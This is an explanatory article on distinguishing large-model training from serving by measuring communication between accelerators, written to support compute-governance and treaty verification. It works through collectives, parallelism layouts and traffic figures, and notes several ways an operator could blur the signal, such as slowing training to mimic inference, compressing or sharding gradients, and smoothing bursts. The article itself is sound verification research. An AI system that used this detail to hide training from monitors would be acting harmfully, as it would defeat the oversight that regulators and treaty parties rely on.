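# Telling data-parallel training from model serving by communication between chips

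## What moves between chips when a model is trained or served

A large language model is a set of numbers, called weights, and a program that uses them to predict text. Its developers first train it, adjusting the weights over a huge body of text, and then serve it, using the finished weights to answer users. Either job can be too large for a single chip. A model with 100 billion weights fills about 200 gigabytes at two bytes per weight, and *The Life of a Token* (Avesani, Gu and colleagues, 2026), a tutorial on the network traffic of training, puts the memory needed for training at four to ten times the size of the model. Operators therefore split the work among many accelerators (chips built for AI computation, usually GPUs), which must exchange data as they work. Someone who can measure that exchange without reading its contents may want to know which of the two jobs produced it.

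### Who asks, and why they look at the network

In *Governing Through the Cloud*, Heim, Fist and colleagues (2024) proposed that firms renting out computing power sort their customers' large workloads into training and inference (the usual technical word for serving) to help regulators check what developers report. Providers already record how much data passes between nodes, which are servers with several accelerators each, to keep their services running. Heim and colleagues expected very large training runs to show characteristic patterns of communication within and between nodes. They were less confident about how accurate the sorting would be. Classifiers had reached 95% accuracy at distinguishing AI workloads across ten model architectures, but that is a different task from telling training from serving, and even a 5% error rate may be too high if each false alarm means reporting a customer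 to a regulator.

In January 2025, a new order revoked US Executive Order 14110, the rule that Heim and colleagues used as their case study. The EU AI Act still attaches extra duties to general-purpose models trained with more than 10^25 floating-point operations (FLOP). According to Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, the EU, the US and the UK all relied on figures supplied by developers as of April 2026, and none had an independent technical means of checking them.

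Parties to a treaty would have a stronger reason to check. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, drafted an agreement led by the United States and China that would ban training above 10^24 FLOP, require approval and monitoring for runs between 10^22 and 10^24, and let people keep using existing models. Chips everywhere would be running legitimately at full load, so the draft's monitoring of chips starts with separating inference on existing models from the training of new ones. Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, describe a milder slowdown in which companies would log all their computing by type of workload and publish the shares. In their worked example, research on new capabilities falls from 66% of the total to 20%, while 51% goes to serving customers.

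Interest in such checks has grown. The United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) listed the split of computing power between training and inference among the things outsiders could verify now or soon. The Institute for Progress, a US think tank, reports that in July 2026 more than 1,300 employees of frontier AI companies asked the US government to build the capacity to pace automated AI research through international coordination. *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026) discusses infrastructure-based verification as one of three complementary approaches.

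Training and serving are hard to tell apart at the level of the chip, where both are basic arithmetic, as Scher and Thiergart (2025) point out in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*. An inspector could tell them apart by reading the code, but the code is among the most sensitive things a developer owns. External signals such as power draw reveal less, and an operator could easily fake many of them, for instance by training 20% slower to resemble inference. Scher and Thiergart judge limits on the bandwidth between groups of chips harder to get around, because high-bandwidth communication is a key requirement for training the best models. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) also stresses this requirement. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes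 a more intrusive option, in which devices would intercept the data itself and compare it with what the operator has declared.

### The two jobs

In each training step, the chips process a batch of text split into word fragments called tokens. GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model, was trained with batches of about 3.2 million tokens. In the forward pass, the tokens go through the model's layers in order. Each layer turns the previous layer's intermediate results, called activations, into new ones, until the model predicts the next token at every position. In the backward pass, the chips go through the layers in reverse and compute, for every weight, how the prediction error would change if that weight changed slightly. These numbers, one per weight, make up the gradient. In the optimizer step, the chips use the gradient to update the weights, then move on to the next batch.

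Serving needs only the forward pass, and the weights stay fixed throughout. *KernelSight-LM* (Yao, Kim and colleagues, 2026), a simulator of serving performance, divides serving into the usual phases of prefill, in which the chips process the whole prompt in parallel, and decode, in which they generate the answer one token at a time. To avoid recomputing earlier tokens, the chips keep intermediate results for them in a store called the KV cache.

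The difference that matters for the network is size. The gradient is as large as the model, however much text the chips have just processed, while activations grow with the number of tokens in progress. Avesani and colleagues use a small model of about 128 million weights, similar to GPT-2. Its gradient, at two bytes per number, is 256 megabytes (MB). Its activations for 32 sequences of 1,024 tokens, with 768 numbers per token, are about 50 MB.

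### Collectives

Chips exchange most of this data through collectives, operations in which every chip in a group takes part. Suppose four chips hold four numbers each. The table shows what each chip holds at the start and after each operation.

| Chip | At the start | After reduce-scatter | After all-reduce | After all-to-all |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1, 2, 3, 4 | 1111 | 1111, 2222, 3333, 4444 | 1, 10, 100, 1000 |
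| B | 10, 20, 30, 40 | 2222 | 1111, 2222, 3333, 4444 | 2, 20, 200, 2000 |
| C | 100, 200, 300, 400 | 3333 | 1111, 2222, 3333, 4444 | 3, 30, 300, 3000 |
| D | 1000, 2000, 3000, 4000 | 4444 | 1111, 2222, 3333, 4444 | 4, 40, 400, 4000 |

An all-reduce adds the chips' data position by position and gives every chip the whole sum. A reduce-scatter does the same addition but leaves each chip with a different piece of the sum. In an all-gather, each chip shares its piece with all the others, so a reduce-scatter followed by an all-gather gives the same result as an all-reduce. In an all-to-all, each chip sends different data to each of the other chips, and no addition takes place.

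How many bytes an all-reduce puts on the wire depends on how the chips carry it out. If each of P members simply sent its whole data, of size S, to all the others, each would send (P − 1) × S. The ring method is much cheaper. The chips form a circle and cut the data into P pieces of size S/P. In the example, B sends its first number, 10, to C, which adds 100 and passes 110 to D, which adds 1000 and passes 1110 to A, which adds 1 and holds the finished sum, 1111. The other three pieces travel round the circle at the same time, each starting one place further on. After P − 1 rounds every chip has one finished piece, which completes the reduce-scatter. The finished pieces then go round for another P − 1 rounds, which is the all-gather. Each chip has sent one piece of size S/P in each of 2(P − 1) rounds, so

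bytes sent by each member = 2(P − 1)/P × S.

In a ring all-reduce of S bytes across P chips, each chip sends 2(P − 1)/P × S bytes. That is 1.5 S for four chips and 1.75 S for eight, and it stays below 2 S for a group of any size. The whole group sends 2(P − 1) × S. A tree all-reduce moves the same total in fewer rounds, which suits small messages, but some chips carry more of the traffic than others. The cluster's communication library picks the method, so the same all-reduce can produce different traffic on individual links.

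Avesani and colleagues also timed a small training job over 10 Gb/s links, which provides a rough check of the formula. According to the formula, going from two chips to four should raise the bytes per chip by 50%, and the measured all-reduce time rose by 47%, from 170 to 250 milliseconds. Going from two chips to seven should raise the bytes per chip by 71%, but the time doubled. Latency, software overhead and slow members of the group add time without adding bytes, so the formula predicts volume better than time.

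In an all-to-all among P chips, each chip divides its data, of size S, into P pieces, keeps one and sends one to each other chip. If the pieces are equal in size, each chip sends (P − 1)/P × S in total.

### Four ways to divide the work

**Data parallelism** runs several complete copies of the model on different text. The copies must stay identical, so the chips combine their gradients before each optimizer step, usually with an all-reduce. If eight chips each hold a copy of the small model, S is 256 MB, and in a ring each chip sends 448 MB per step. Sharded versions save memory by dividing the gradients or weights among the chips. They split the all-reduce into its two halves and run them at different times.

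**Tensor parallelism** divides the matrices inside each layer among several chips. Each chip then has only a partial result, so the group combines the results with two all-reduces per layer in the forward pass and two more in the backward pass. These all-reduces carry activations. In the small model, each one carries 50 MB, and one occurs about every 1.5 milliseconds during the forward pass. The model's 12 layers require 48 all-reduces, in which each of eight chips sends a total of about 4.2 GB, more than nine times what it sends in the gradient exchange. A large volume of all-reduce traffic therefore doesn't by itself show that chips are combining gradients.

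**Pipeline parallelism** puts successive groups of layers on different chips. Each chip sends its output activations to the next chip. In training, the backward pass sends the gradients with respect to those activations back to the previous chip. These gradients are the same size as the activations, and they go directly between neighbouring chips without a collective operation.

**Expert parallelism** puts the experts of a mixture-of-experts model on different chips. Some of the model's layers contain many of these alternative sub-networks, and a router picks one or a few of them for each token. One all-to-all sends the tokens to their experts and a second returns the results. The backward pass needs two more. In the small example, with eight chips, one expert per token and tokens spread evenly, each chip sends about 44 MB per all-to-all. In practice, routing depends on the text, so the amounts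 vary from chip to chip.

Large training jobs combine several kinds of parallelism. Suppose 64 chips hold four copies of a model, with each copy spread over 16 chips as two pipeline stages of eight. Each chip belongs to a tensor group of eight, exchanges activations with a chip in the other stage, and combines gradients with the three chips that hold the same sixteenth of the weights in the other copies. S in the gradient all-reduce is therefore a sixteenth of the full gradient. An observer sees all three kinds of traffic superimposed on the same machines.

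Without the backward pass and the optimizer step, three of the four patterns survive at half strength.

| Form of parallelism | In training | In serving |
|---|---|---|
| Data | One gradient all-reduce per optimizer step | No exchange needed |
| Tensor | Four all-reduces per layer | Two per layer |
| Pipeline | Activations forward, their gradients back | Activations forward |
| Expert | Four all-to-alls per expert layer | Two per expert layer |

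Message size only partly distinguishes training from serving. If a serving system processes 32 prompts of 1,024 tokens together in prefill, each tensor-parallel all-reduce carries 50 MB, the same as in the training example. In decode, each request contributes one token at a time, so each all-reduce for the same 32 requests carries about 49 KB.

### Fast links and slow links

These exchanges don't all travel over the same links. Inside a node, the accelerators usually have dedicated links to one another. *De-risking Interconnect Limits for AI Verification* (Sarbakysh and Moskvin, 2026) gives a speed of about 600 gigabytes per second for NVLink, Nvidia's version, in a production server with A100 chips. The two nodes of the paper's own test cluster were connected by a single 100-gigabit Ethernet link, which carries 12.5 gigabytes per second. Large clusters often narrow this gap by giving each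 node several network interfaces. Newer designs also extend the fast links beyond one server, for example to a rack of 72 GPUs. A group of accelerators joined this way and treated as one unit is called a pod.

Engineers normally keep tensor parallelism inside a node or pod because it requires an all-reduce every millisecond or two. Pipeline and data parallelism tolerate the slower network better and can span many nodes. The gradient exchange of a large training job therefore usually has to cross the network between pods, while much of the traffic common to training and serving stays within a pod.

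### Why an all-reduce does not settle the question

Only one of the four patterns, the exchange of gradients between model copies, has no counterpart in serving. Sarbakysh and Moskvin base their case for bandwidth caps on the fact that training copies must synchronise, whereas a serving copy can answer its users without data from another. They limit this claim to current methods, since newer training algorithms let copies synchronise far less often. Serving still uses the network to load weights and, in some systems, to move KV caches between machines.

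The backward-pass communication in the other patterns also occurs only in training, but it is harder to use as evidence. The extra all-reduces and all-to-alls run among the same chips as the forward ones and carry messages of the same size. Traffic returning along a pipeline would be stronger evidence, but not every training job has a pipeline.

An outsider who detects a single all-reduce among eight chips cannot tell from that alone whether the job is training or serving. Each chip may hold a whole copy of the model, in which case the chips are combining gradients and the job is training. Or the chips may share one copy and be combining the partial results of a layer, which happens in both training and serving. In a ring all-reduce, each chip sends 1.75 times the data size in either case, so that ratio does not distinguish them.

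## The traffic of data-parallel training

A single all-reduce could come from training or serving, but a training job runs its collectives in the same order at every step. The gradient exchange always comes after the model copies have worked through a batch and before they can finish the next one.

### One step in order

Each copy's share of a batch is usually too large for its activations to fit in memory at once, so the chips split it into micro-batches. They run a forward and a backward pass on each micro-batch and add the new gradient to a running total. This is called gradient accumulation. Avesani and colleagues give an example with a batch of 524,288 tokens and eight copies of their small model. Each chip can handle 32,768 tokens at a time, so it runs two rounds of passes before exchanging gradients once. With only two chips, each would need eight rounds before the exchange, and the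 gradient would still be 256 MB.

Tensor-parallel all-reduces run during every pass. Many training systems save memory by discarding most activations in the forward pass and recomputing them in the backward pass. This repeats each layer's two forward all-reduces, so Li, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Analyzing Communication Predictability in LLM Training*, count six all-reduces per layer instead of four.

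A chip in a pipeline also exchanges data with its neighbours for every micro-batch and spends part of the step waiting for them. With p stages and m micro-batches, it is idle for about (p − 1)/(p − 1 + m) of the step, or 27% with four stages and eight micro-batches.

The running total is complete only after the backward pass of the last micro-batch. Chips that hold the same part of the model in different copies then combine their totals, the optimizer updates the weights, and the next step begins.

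The stages of a pipeline don't all start exchanging gradients at the same time. Ye, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Traffic Matrix*, profiled a training step of a 7-billion-parameter GPT model on 16 GPUs, assuming an ideal 400 Gb/s network. They ran two copies of the model, each split into four pipeline stages of two GPUs. Pipeline traffic between pods came in bursts at a constant rate. Gradient traffic rose and fell stepwise, because the last stage finishes its backward work first and starts exchanging gradients while the earlier stages are still computing. At its peak, the gradient exchange needed four 400 Gb/s channels out of a pod, compared with two for pipeline traffic.

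A step typically lasts a few seconds, according to Ye and colleagues. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* estimates 6.2 seconds per step for a Llama training run.

### Seventy billion parameters on 512 chips

Suppose 64 nodes of eight chips train a model with 70 billion weights. The eight chips in each node split one copy of the model through tensor parallelism, with no pipeline parallelism, so there are 64 copies. At two bytes per weight, the whole gradient is 140 GB, and each chip holds an eighth of it, 17.5 GB. Each chip has to combine its eighth with the same eighth from 63 other chips, one in each of the other nodes.

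The job also shards its optimizer state. An optimizer usually keeps several extra numbers for every weight, such as running averages of past gradients, and it would be wasteful for all 64 copies to store the same ones. Each chip therefore looks after a 64th of its slice. A reduce-scatter gives it the summed gradient for that piece, it updates the corresponding weights, and an all-gather distributes the new weights to the other 63. Each half of the exchange costs 63/64 of 17.5 GB, so

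bytes sent by each chip = 2 × 63/64 × 17.5 GB ≈ 34.5 GB per step.

If every chip has its own 400 Gb/s (50 GB/s) network connection, the exchange takes at least 0.7 seconds. That is 7% of a 10-second step, and over that step each chip sends an average of about 3.4 GB per second.

The size of the gradient exchange does not depend on the number of tokens in the batch. Doubling the batch would make the step nearly twice as long but leave the exchange at 34.5 GB. Tensor-parallel traffic, by contrast, grows in proportion to the number of tokens. If the model has 80 layers, with 8,192 numbers per token, and the batch is 4.2 million tokens, each chip sends about 600 GB per step to the other chips in its node, some 17 times what it sends to other copies of the model. Doubling the batch would raise the traffic within the node to about 1,200 GB per chip.

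The total traffic a copy sends also doesn't depend on how many chips share it. The eight chips of a node together send 276 GB, which is 2 × 63/64 times the full gradient. If each copy were spread over 16 chips, each chip would send half as much.

### Sharding the rest of the model

*ZeRO* (2019) introduced three levels of sharding, which divide the training state among copies. ZeRO-1 divides the optimizer state, and ZeRO-2 also divides the gradients. Both send as many bytes as a plain all-reduce, but the update happens between the all-reduce's two halves. ZeRO-3 and PyTorch's fully sharded data parallelism (FSDP) also divide the weights.

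With full sharding, each chip permanently holds only part of the weights it computes with. The chips gather each layer's weights from one another before computing that layer, then discard them. They gather the weights again for the backward pass, taking the layers in reverse order, and then reduce-scatter the gradients. This takes three transfers of model size, compared with two for plain data parallelism, so the traffic is 1.5 times as high.

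The factor of 1.5 assumes one forward and one backward pass per step. If the chips process eight micro-batches per step and discard the weights after every pass, they need 16 all-gathers. In the 70-billion-parameter example, these alone come to 276 GB per chip. The traffic then does depend on how the operator splits the batch.

| Scheme in the 70-billion example | Sent by each chip per step | Timing |
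|---|---|---|
| Plain all-reduce | 34.5 GB | All before the update |
| Sharded optimizer state | 34.5 GB | Half before the update, half after |
| Full sharding, one micro-batch | 51.7 GB | Weights in both passes, gradients in the backward pass |
| Full sharding, eight micro-batches | 293 GB or more | The same, with the weights gathered 16 times |

*ZeRO++* (2023) reduces traffic between nodes under full sharding with one micro-batch from three times the model size to 0.75 times. It halves the forward all-gather by sending the weights in a more compact number format, eliminates the backward all-gather between nodes by keeping a second set of weights inside each node, and cuts the reduce-scatter to a quarter by compressing the gradients. An observer who expects exactly two or three times the model size will therefore miss some training jobs.

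Very large jobs often use a hybrid in which each group of chips holds a complete copy of the model, fully sharded among the chips in the group. *Collective Communication for 100k+ GPUs* (Si, Balaji and colleagues, 2025) describes Meta's communication software for Llama 4, which uses this arrangement with groups of about 4,000 GPUs. The repeated weight all-gathers stay within a group. The groups all-reduce gradients with each other at the end of each step, so the traffic between them resembles that of plain data parallelism.

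Slow networks can lead smaller operators to do the same. Lablup's *From Detection to Recovery* (2026), a study of a 504-GPU production cluster in South Korea, reports that throughput with FSDP fell by 22% when the engineers went from 16 nodes to 60, and that they switched to hybrid sharding to recover the lost throughput.

### Overlap with computation

In practice, engineers try to keep the chips computing during the gradient exchange, without the pause described so far. The backward pass finishes the gradients of the last layers first, so the chips can start sending those while they work on earlier layers.

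This can spread the traffic only so far. Gradients from earlier micro-batches are only part of the sum, so the chips have to wait for the last micro-batch unless they exchange each one's gradients separately, which sends more bytes. Suppose the 10-second step has eight micro-batches of 1.25 seconds, and the backward pass takes two-thirds of each. The chips can then spread the 17.2 GB reduce-scatter over the last 0.83 seconds of the step, using about 40% of the link instead of saturating it for a third of a second. They can also begin the next forward pass while updated weights for later layers are still arriving. The burst becomes lower and longer, and extends from the end of one step into the start of the next, but the link between nodes would still be quiet for more than eight seconds out of ten.

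Full sharding removes that quiet period because weights cross the network in every pass. A pipeline between nodes also removes it, although its transfers are much smaller.

Si and colleagues say that the data-parallel collectives of large training runs move large volumes of data but are "often well hidden" behind other work, which means the chips don't have to wait for them. The bytes still cross the network, so this overlap obscures the exchange much less in a count of bytes than in a record of when chips are idle.

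The software can smooth the traffic further. To avoid congestion in the all-reduce between groups, which may cross several data centre buildings, Meta's engineers send the data in 8 MB chunks and cap how many may be in flight at once. A gradient exchange of many gigabytes then looks like a long stream of equal pieces.

### What measurements show

Companies that run large training clusters describe the traffic similarly. Meta (2024) reports fewer and less varied flows than in ordinary data centres, with repetitive patterns that switch on and off within milliseconds and a very large volume in each burst. @Scale's *Alibaba HPN* contrasts the millions of small flows in general cloud computing with a few periodic bursts per machine in training, at rates such as 400 Gb/s. Zhejiang Lab has published raw training logs and network traffic data from a cluster of 2,000 A100 GPUs.

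Li and colleagues provide the most detailed measurements. They trained a 39-billion-parameter GPT model on 64 GPUs with two layouts and mapped how much data each pair of GPUs exchanged. The two layouts produced quite different maps, and the researchers could predict each map from the layout and the model's dimensions without running the job.

They also recorded one GPU's transmissions during a step of a 145-billion-parameter model. The traffic switched on and off regularly in repeated blocks, one for the forward pass and one for the backward pass of each micro-batch. All of it was tensor and pipeline traffic. The paper's list of configurations shows the model spread over 64 GPUs as a single copy, so there were no other copies to exchange gradients with, as there would be in data-parallel training. On-off traffic in regular blocks is therefore a sign that a model is split over many chips,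 but it is little help in telling whether the chips are exchanging gradients.

In the same study, tensor traffic made up more than 99% of all bytes, and the gradient exchange took only about 1% of a step. *MonkeyTree* (Zabreyko, Wang and Ghobadi, 2026) reports that data-parallel traffic dominates. The two results are consistent because *MonkeyTree* describes a system for reducing congestion between training jobs that share a network, and so considers only traffic that leaves the servers. Its figures are for 128 GPUs, with tensor groups of eight, four pipeline stages and four copies of the model.

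| One step on 128 GPUs | Llama 3 70B | GPT-3 175B | Leaves the server? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tensor parallelism | 35.8 TB | 68.8 TB | No |
| Data parallelism | 840 GB | 2.1 TB | Yes |
| Pipeline parallelism | 48 GB | 72 GB | Yes |

Zabreyko and colleagues write that data-parallel traffic is 7.5 times pipeline traffic for Llama and 29.4 times for GPT-3. The Llama figure looks like a misprint, since their own totals give 17.5. The data-parallel totals exactly match the ring formula for four copies (2 × 3 × 140 GB and 2 × 3 × 350 GB), so the comparison seems to be a calculation rather than an independent measurement.

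Both ratios depend heavily on the local batch size, assumed to be 16 here. Pipeline traffic grows with the batch but gradient traffic doesn't, so for Llama the two would be equal at a local batch size of 280. Someone monitoring traffic between servers can expect gradients to stand out in a job like this one, but not in every job with a pipeline.

The layout also explains why gradient exchange took so little time in Li and colleagues' runs. Their larger data-parallel runs had only two copies of the model, each spread over 16 or 32 GPUs. By the ring formula, each GPU training their 76-billion-parameter model sent about 4.75 GB per step, compared with 34.5 GB in the 70-billion example with 64 copies. Li and colleagues expect gradient exchange's share of step time to stay small at larger scale, because GPU memory limits how much gradient each chip can hold. But going from two copies to many nearly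 doubles the bytes each chip sends. Slow links have a larger effect. On Avesani and colleagues' seven GPUs with 10 Gb/s links, gradient exchange took 24.5% of the step.

*Supercharging Packet-level Network Simulation of Large Model Training via Memoization and Fast-Forwarding* (Long, Gao and colleagues, 2026) counts how often the same set of flows meets on the same links, with the aim of speeding up simulations by skipping repeats. In simulated training of GPT-13B and a mixture-of-experts model on 128 GPUs, these patterns repeated more than 1,200 times per step. With GPT-175B and a larger mixture-of-experts model on 1,024 GPUs, they repeated nearly 40,000 times per step. A recorded trace of GPT-18B training on 256 A100 GPUs contained 65,870 instances of 1,488 distinct patterns, and its flow rates were steady 98.8% of the time.

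These counts include pipeline transfers as well as gradients, so they show that a training job repeats itself, but not that it has several copies of the model. Long and colleagues also warn that traffic in public clouds, where many customers share the network, repeats less and settles less often. A cloud provider trying to pick out one customer's training job may have to work with such traffic.

### What an operator can and cannot change

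The data-parallel algorithm requires a volume of traffic on the order of the model's size. The exact multiple depends on engineering choices about number format, compression and sharding.

The algorithm also determines the groups, which stay the same as long as the layout does. Tools such as SkeletonHunter and LLMPrism use this regularity to infer a job's structure from network records. The communication library chooses which pairs of chips within a group exchange data. Zabreyko and colleagues note that in a ring, each GPU sends most of its network traffic to a single partner, and a group that spans several racks produces one flow out of each rack and one into it. Si and colleagues replaced rings with other methods for some sharded collectives because a ring needs too many rounds at their scale. In recursive doubling, for example, each chip exchanges data with a different partner in each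 round, so a chip in a group of 64 has six partners over six rounds.

The set of groups in the all-reduce can also change during a run. When a machine fails in Meta's hybrid scheme, its whole group drops out, the other groups continue with a smaller all-reduce, and a repaired group joins later.

Synchrony is the hardest property to remove. No copy can finish its update until the others have contributed, so a single slow machine delays the entire job. Lablup describes this for the gradient all-reduce on its cluster, where operators repeatedly took slow nodes out of service. Training can also be interrupted, as when Meta counted 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days, almost eight a day, while training Llama 3 405B on up to 16,384 GPUs. An observer should therefore look for machines that stop and start together rather than for a rhythm without interruptions.

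A sharp burst followed by silence, by contrast, depends on particular choices: no overlap between communication and computation, no full sharding, no pipeline between nodes and no other traffic on the same links. Lablup's cluster has a separate storage network, so loading data and saving checkpoints (copies of the training state to restart from) don't add traffic to the network that carries gradients. On a shared network, checkpoints would add large periodic bursts.

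All this holds for training in which the copies synchronise at every step. Low-communication methods such as DiLoCo synchronise less often, and reinforcement learning mixes training with large amounts of text generation.

### Mixture-of-experts models

Expert parallelism adds all-to-alls throughout the step, and unlike tensor traffic, they often leave the node. Long and colleagues report that expert-parallel groups typically have up to 64 GPUs. A group of 64 fits inside a 72-GPU rack but spans eight ordinary servers, and the traffic between those servers fills the intervals between gradient exchanges. In their simulations, flow rates were steady about 97.5% of the time for mixture-of-experts models, compared with over 99% for dense models, in which every token uses all the weights.

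The amount of traffic also varies with the routing. Li and colleagues tracked a mixture-of-experts model with 1.3 billion parameters over its first 500 steps. Traffic became more even across pairs of GPUs as the router learned to spread tokens among the experts. The average volume rose because this router, which could pick one or two experts for each token, increasingly picked two.

Within a step, though, the traffic follows a strict pattern. The second all-to-all in a layer reverses the first, so whatever A sent to B goes back from B to A. In the backward pass, gradients take the same routes as the tokens did, so both patterns occur again. Li and colleagues confirmed this by measuring all four all-to-alls in one layer. Serving has no backward pass, so each pair of all-to-alls occurs only once, and the next tokens bring new routes. Li and colleagues used the repetition to predict traffic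 but did not test it as a way of recognising training.

Gradients still have to cross between copies, but the groups of chips that combine them are more complicated. Suppose eight chips divide the experts among themselves and each holds a full copy of everything else, such as the attention layers. Each chip combines the gradients of the shared layers with every other chip, both in its own set of eight and in all the other sets. It combines an expert's gradients only with the chips in other sets that hold the same expert. Each chip therefore belongs to two gradient groups of different sizes.

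A mixture-of-experts model also has more gradient to exchange between copies than a dense model that does the same computation per token. Each token uses only a few experts, but a batch of millions of tokens normally reaches all of them, so the exchange has to cover every expert.

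## The traffic of large-scale model serving

A data centre serving a large model exchanges no gradients, but it can still send more data over its network than a training job would. The amount depends on how the operator splits the model across chips and whether prefill and decode run on the same machines.

### Splitting layers over several chips

In tensor-parallel serving, the two all-reduces per layer come after the attention block and after the feed-forward block that follows it. Mirzaei and Mitra (2026), in *Characterizing Parallelism Strategies in LLM Inference*, give the size of each message as

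B × S × h × b bytes,

where B is the number of requests in the batch, S the number of tokens per request, h the number of values per token and b the bytes per value. S is the length of the prompt in prefill and 1 in decode.

Xu, Suresh and colleagues (2025), in *Characterizing Communication Patterns in Distributed Large Language Model Inference*, add these messages up over a whole request. If t chips share a model with L layers, the all-reduces make each chip send

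(2L + 1) × (input tokens + output tokens − 1) × h × b × 2(t − 1)/t bytes.

The extra all-reduce comes from the embedding layer, which turns tokens into lists of numbers. The formula subtracts one token because the prefill already produces the first token of the answer. The last factor is the ring formula again.

Llama-3.1-8B has 32 layers and 4,096 two-byte values per token. Xu and colleagues gave it a 128-token prompt, had it generate 128 more tokens, and counted the collectives on two GPUs.

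| Phase | Passes | All-reduces | Size of each | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prefill | 1 | 65 | 1 MB | 68 MB |
| Decode | 127 | 8,255 | 8 KB | 68 MB |

The counts and sizes match the formula, which gives 65 × 255 × 8,192 bytes, or about 136 MB. With two GPUs the ring factor is 1, so each GPU sends 136 MB per request. With four, each would send 204 MB. The GPUs also gather a score for every token in the vocabulary each time they pick one, which adds about 16 MB per request with two GPUs. Decode accounts for most of the communication operations, but in Xu and colleagues' example the bytes divide almost equally between prefill and decode, even though they write that decode dominates the volume.

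Pipeline parallelism needs far less. Splitting the same model into two stages requires about 4 MB of transfers per request.

The experiments served one request at a time with vLLM, a widely used open-source serving program, on nodes with four H100 GPUs. For consistency, Xu and colleagues replaced vLLM's all-reduce routine with Nvidia's standard library and ran the older V0 engine, which the developers had removed by December 2025 (vLLM, *Large Scale Serving*, 2025). The counts follow from the model's structure and should carry over to newer engines, but the timings may not.

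Servers also rarely handle one request at a time. With 128 requests in the batch, a decode all-reduce for Llama-3.1-8B carries 1 MB, the same as an all-reduce in the prefill of one 128-token prompt. Requests join and leave the batch between passes, and *Beyond the Buzz* (Mitra, Borkar and colleagues, 2025) describes systems that mix pieces of new prompts into a decode batch. Message sizes therefore change from pass to pass, and decode messages are small only when the batch contains few requests.

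Batching also makes the total traffic large. Suppose eight chips serve a 70-billion-parameter model with 80 layers and 8,192 values per token, handling 64 requests at once and completing a pass every 25 milliseconds. Each chip sends about 295 MB per pass, or 12 GB per second. That is more than three times the average rate at which each chip sent gradients in the 512-chip training example, although the serving traffic would normally stay inside a node.

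Xu and colleagues measured how much tensor traffic between nodes slows serving. With Llama-3.2-3B on four GPUs in one node, each output token took about 0.86 milliseconds, or 15 microseconds per all-reduce. When they spread the model over eight GPUs in two nodes, the time per token rose to 11.56 milliseconds. Each all-reduce has a fixed start-up delay, which decode incurs thousands of times. Mirzaei and Mitra found that communication could take up 30–40% of decode time, which they attributed to the number of collectives and the delay of each as well as the amount of data. Still, eight-way tensor parallelism across two nodes was the fastest of the four layouts that Xu and colleagues tried for Llama-2-13B, so tensor traffic between nodes does not rule out serving.

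The type of collective is no more reliable a clue. LMSYS's *Deploying DeepSeek with PD Disaggregation and Large-Scale Expert Parallelism* (2025) describes how SGLang, another open-source serving program, replaces the two all-reduces around some layers with one reduce-scatter and one all-gather. This halves the traffic, but it also means that a serving system can use the same pair of collectives as training with sharded optimizer state.

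### Sending tokens to experts

Mixture-of-experts models produce the heaviest serving traffic between nodes. One all-to-all exchange, called the dispatch, sends tokens to their experts, and another, called the combine, returns the results.

DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese open-weight model with 671 billion parameters, has 61 layers, the last 58 of which contain experts. According to the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024), each of those 58 layers has one shared expert that every token uses and 256 others, of which each token uses eight. The report describes decode groups of 320 GPUs in 40 nodes, with each GPU holding one expert from each of those layers.

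By February 2025 the company had changed the layout. DeepSeek's *Day 6* (2025), an overview of the system that serves V3 and the related R1 model, describes prefill groups of 32 GPUs in four nodes and decode groups of 144 GPUs in 18 nodes. DeepSeek duplicates 32 busy experts, for a total of 288 per layer, so each GPU holds nine experts in a prefill group and two in a decode group. Every GPU also has its own copy of the attention layers and the shared expert. According to *Serving Large Language Models on Huawei CloudMatrix384* (2025), the nodes exchange data over a 400 Gb/s InfiniBand network.

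DeepSeek's engineers have published the arithmetic for one layer. Zhao, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *Insights into DeepSeek-V3*, assume that each GPU handles 32 tokens at a time and sends each token to nine experts. A token has about 7,000 values, which take one byte each on the way out and two on the way back. The dispatch is then

32 × 9 × 7,000 × 1 byte ≈ 2 MB,

and the combine is twice that. Together they take 121 microseconds on a 400 Gb/s link. Si and colleagues give a similar figure for Meta's models, a few megabytes per all-to-all in inference.

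Those sizes apply to decode. In prefill, a GPU may process thousands of tokens at once. LMSYS tested 16,384 tokens per GPU, which by the same arithmetic gives a dispatch of more than 900 MB. Each dispatch over the network would be smaller, because the software can split the batch in two and send a token only once to a node that holds several of its experts. Even so, prefill all-to-alls can be a hundred times larger than those in decode.

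High traffic between nodes is poor evidence of training, because the small messages sent during serving add up over 58 layers. DeepSeek reports an average decode output of about 14,800 tokens per second per node, or 1,850 per GPU. If each token goes to eight experts in every expert layer, and one in 18 of those transfers stays within the node, each GPU sends roughly 17 GB per second over the network. This is about a third of what its link can carry and five times the average gradient traffic per chip in the 70-billion-parameter training example.

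vLLM can carry out the exchange with an all-gather and a reduce-scatter, or with libraries written for the purpose, so it doesn't always appear as an all-to-all.

Newer deployments vary in how much of this traffic leaves a pod. LMSYS reproduced DeepSeek's design on 12 ordinary eight-GPU nodes, with decode groups of 72 GPUs spanning nine nodes. NVIDIA describes wide expert parallelism inside a single 72-GPU rack, whose internal links carry 130 terabytes per second in total. Pandey, Sharma and colleagues (2026) plan for the same kind of rack in *Analytical Modeling and Optimal GPU Provisioning for Disaggregated LLM Inference*. In one of their examples, the rack holds three prefill instances of eight GPUs each and three decode instances of 16 each, so all the token exchanges take place inside it.

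Some operators avoid the all-to-all. vLLM's *Following the Bottleneck* (2026) describes a deployment of MiniMax M3, a mixture-of-experts model, on AMD chips. Eight chips split each layer through tensor parallelism and run one collective after the attention block and another after the experts, much as they would for a dense model.

### Moving KV caches between machines

Prefill is limited mainly by how fast a chip can calculate, and decode by how fast it can read its memory. When both run on the same GPUs, a long prompt can delay the other answers in the batch. Expert parallelism makes this worse, since one prompt can delay the whole group of GPUs. Many operators therefore run each phase on its own pool of machines.

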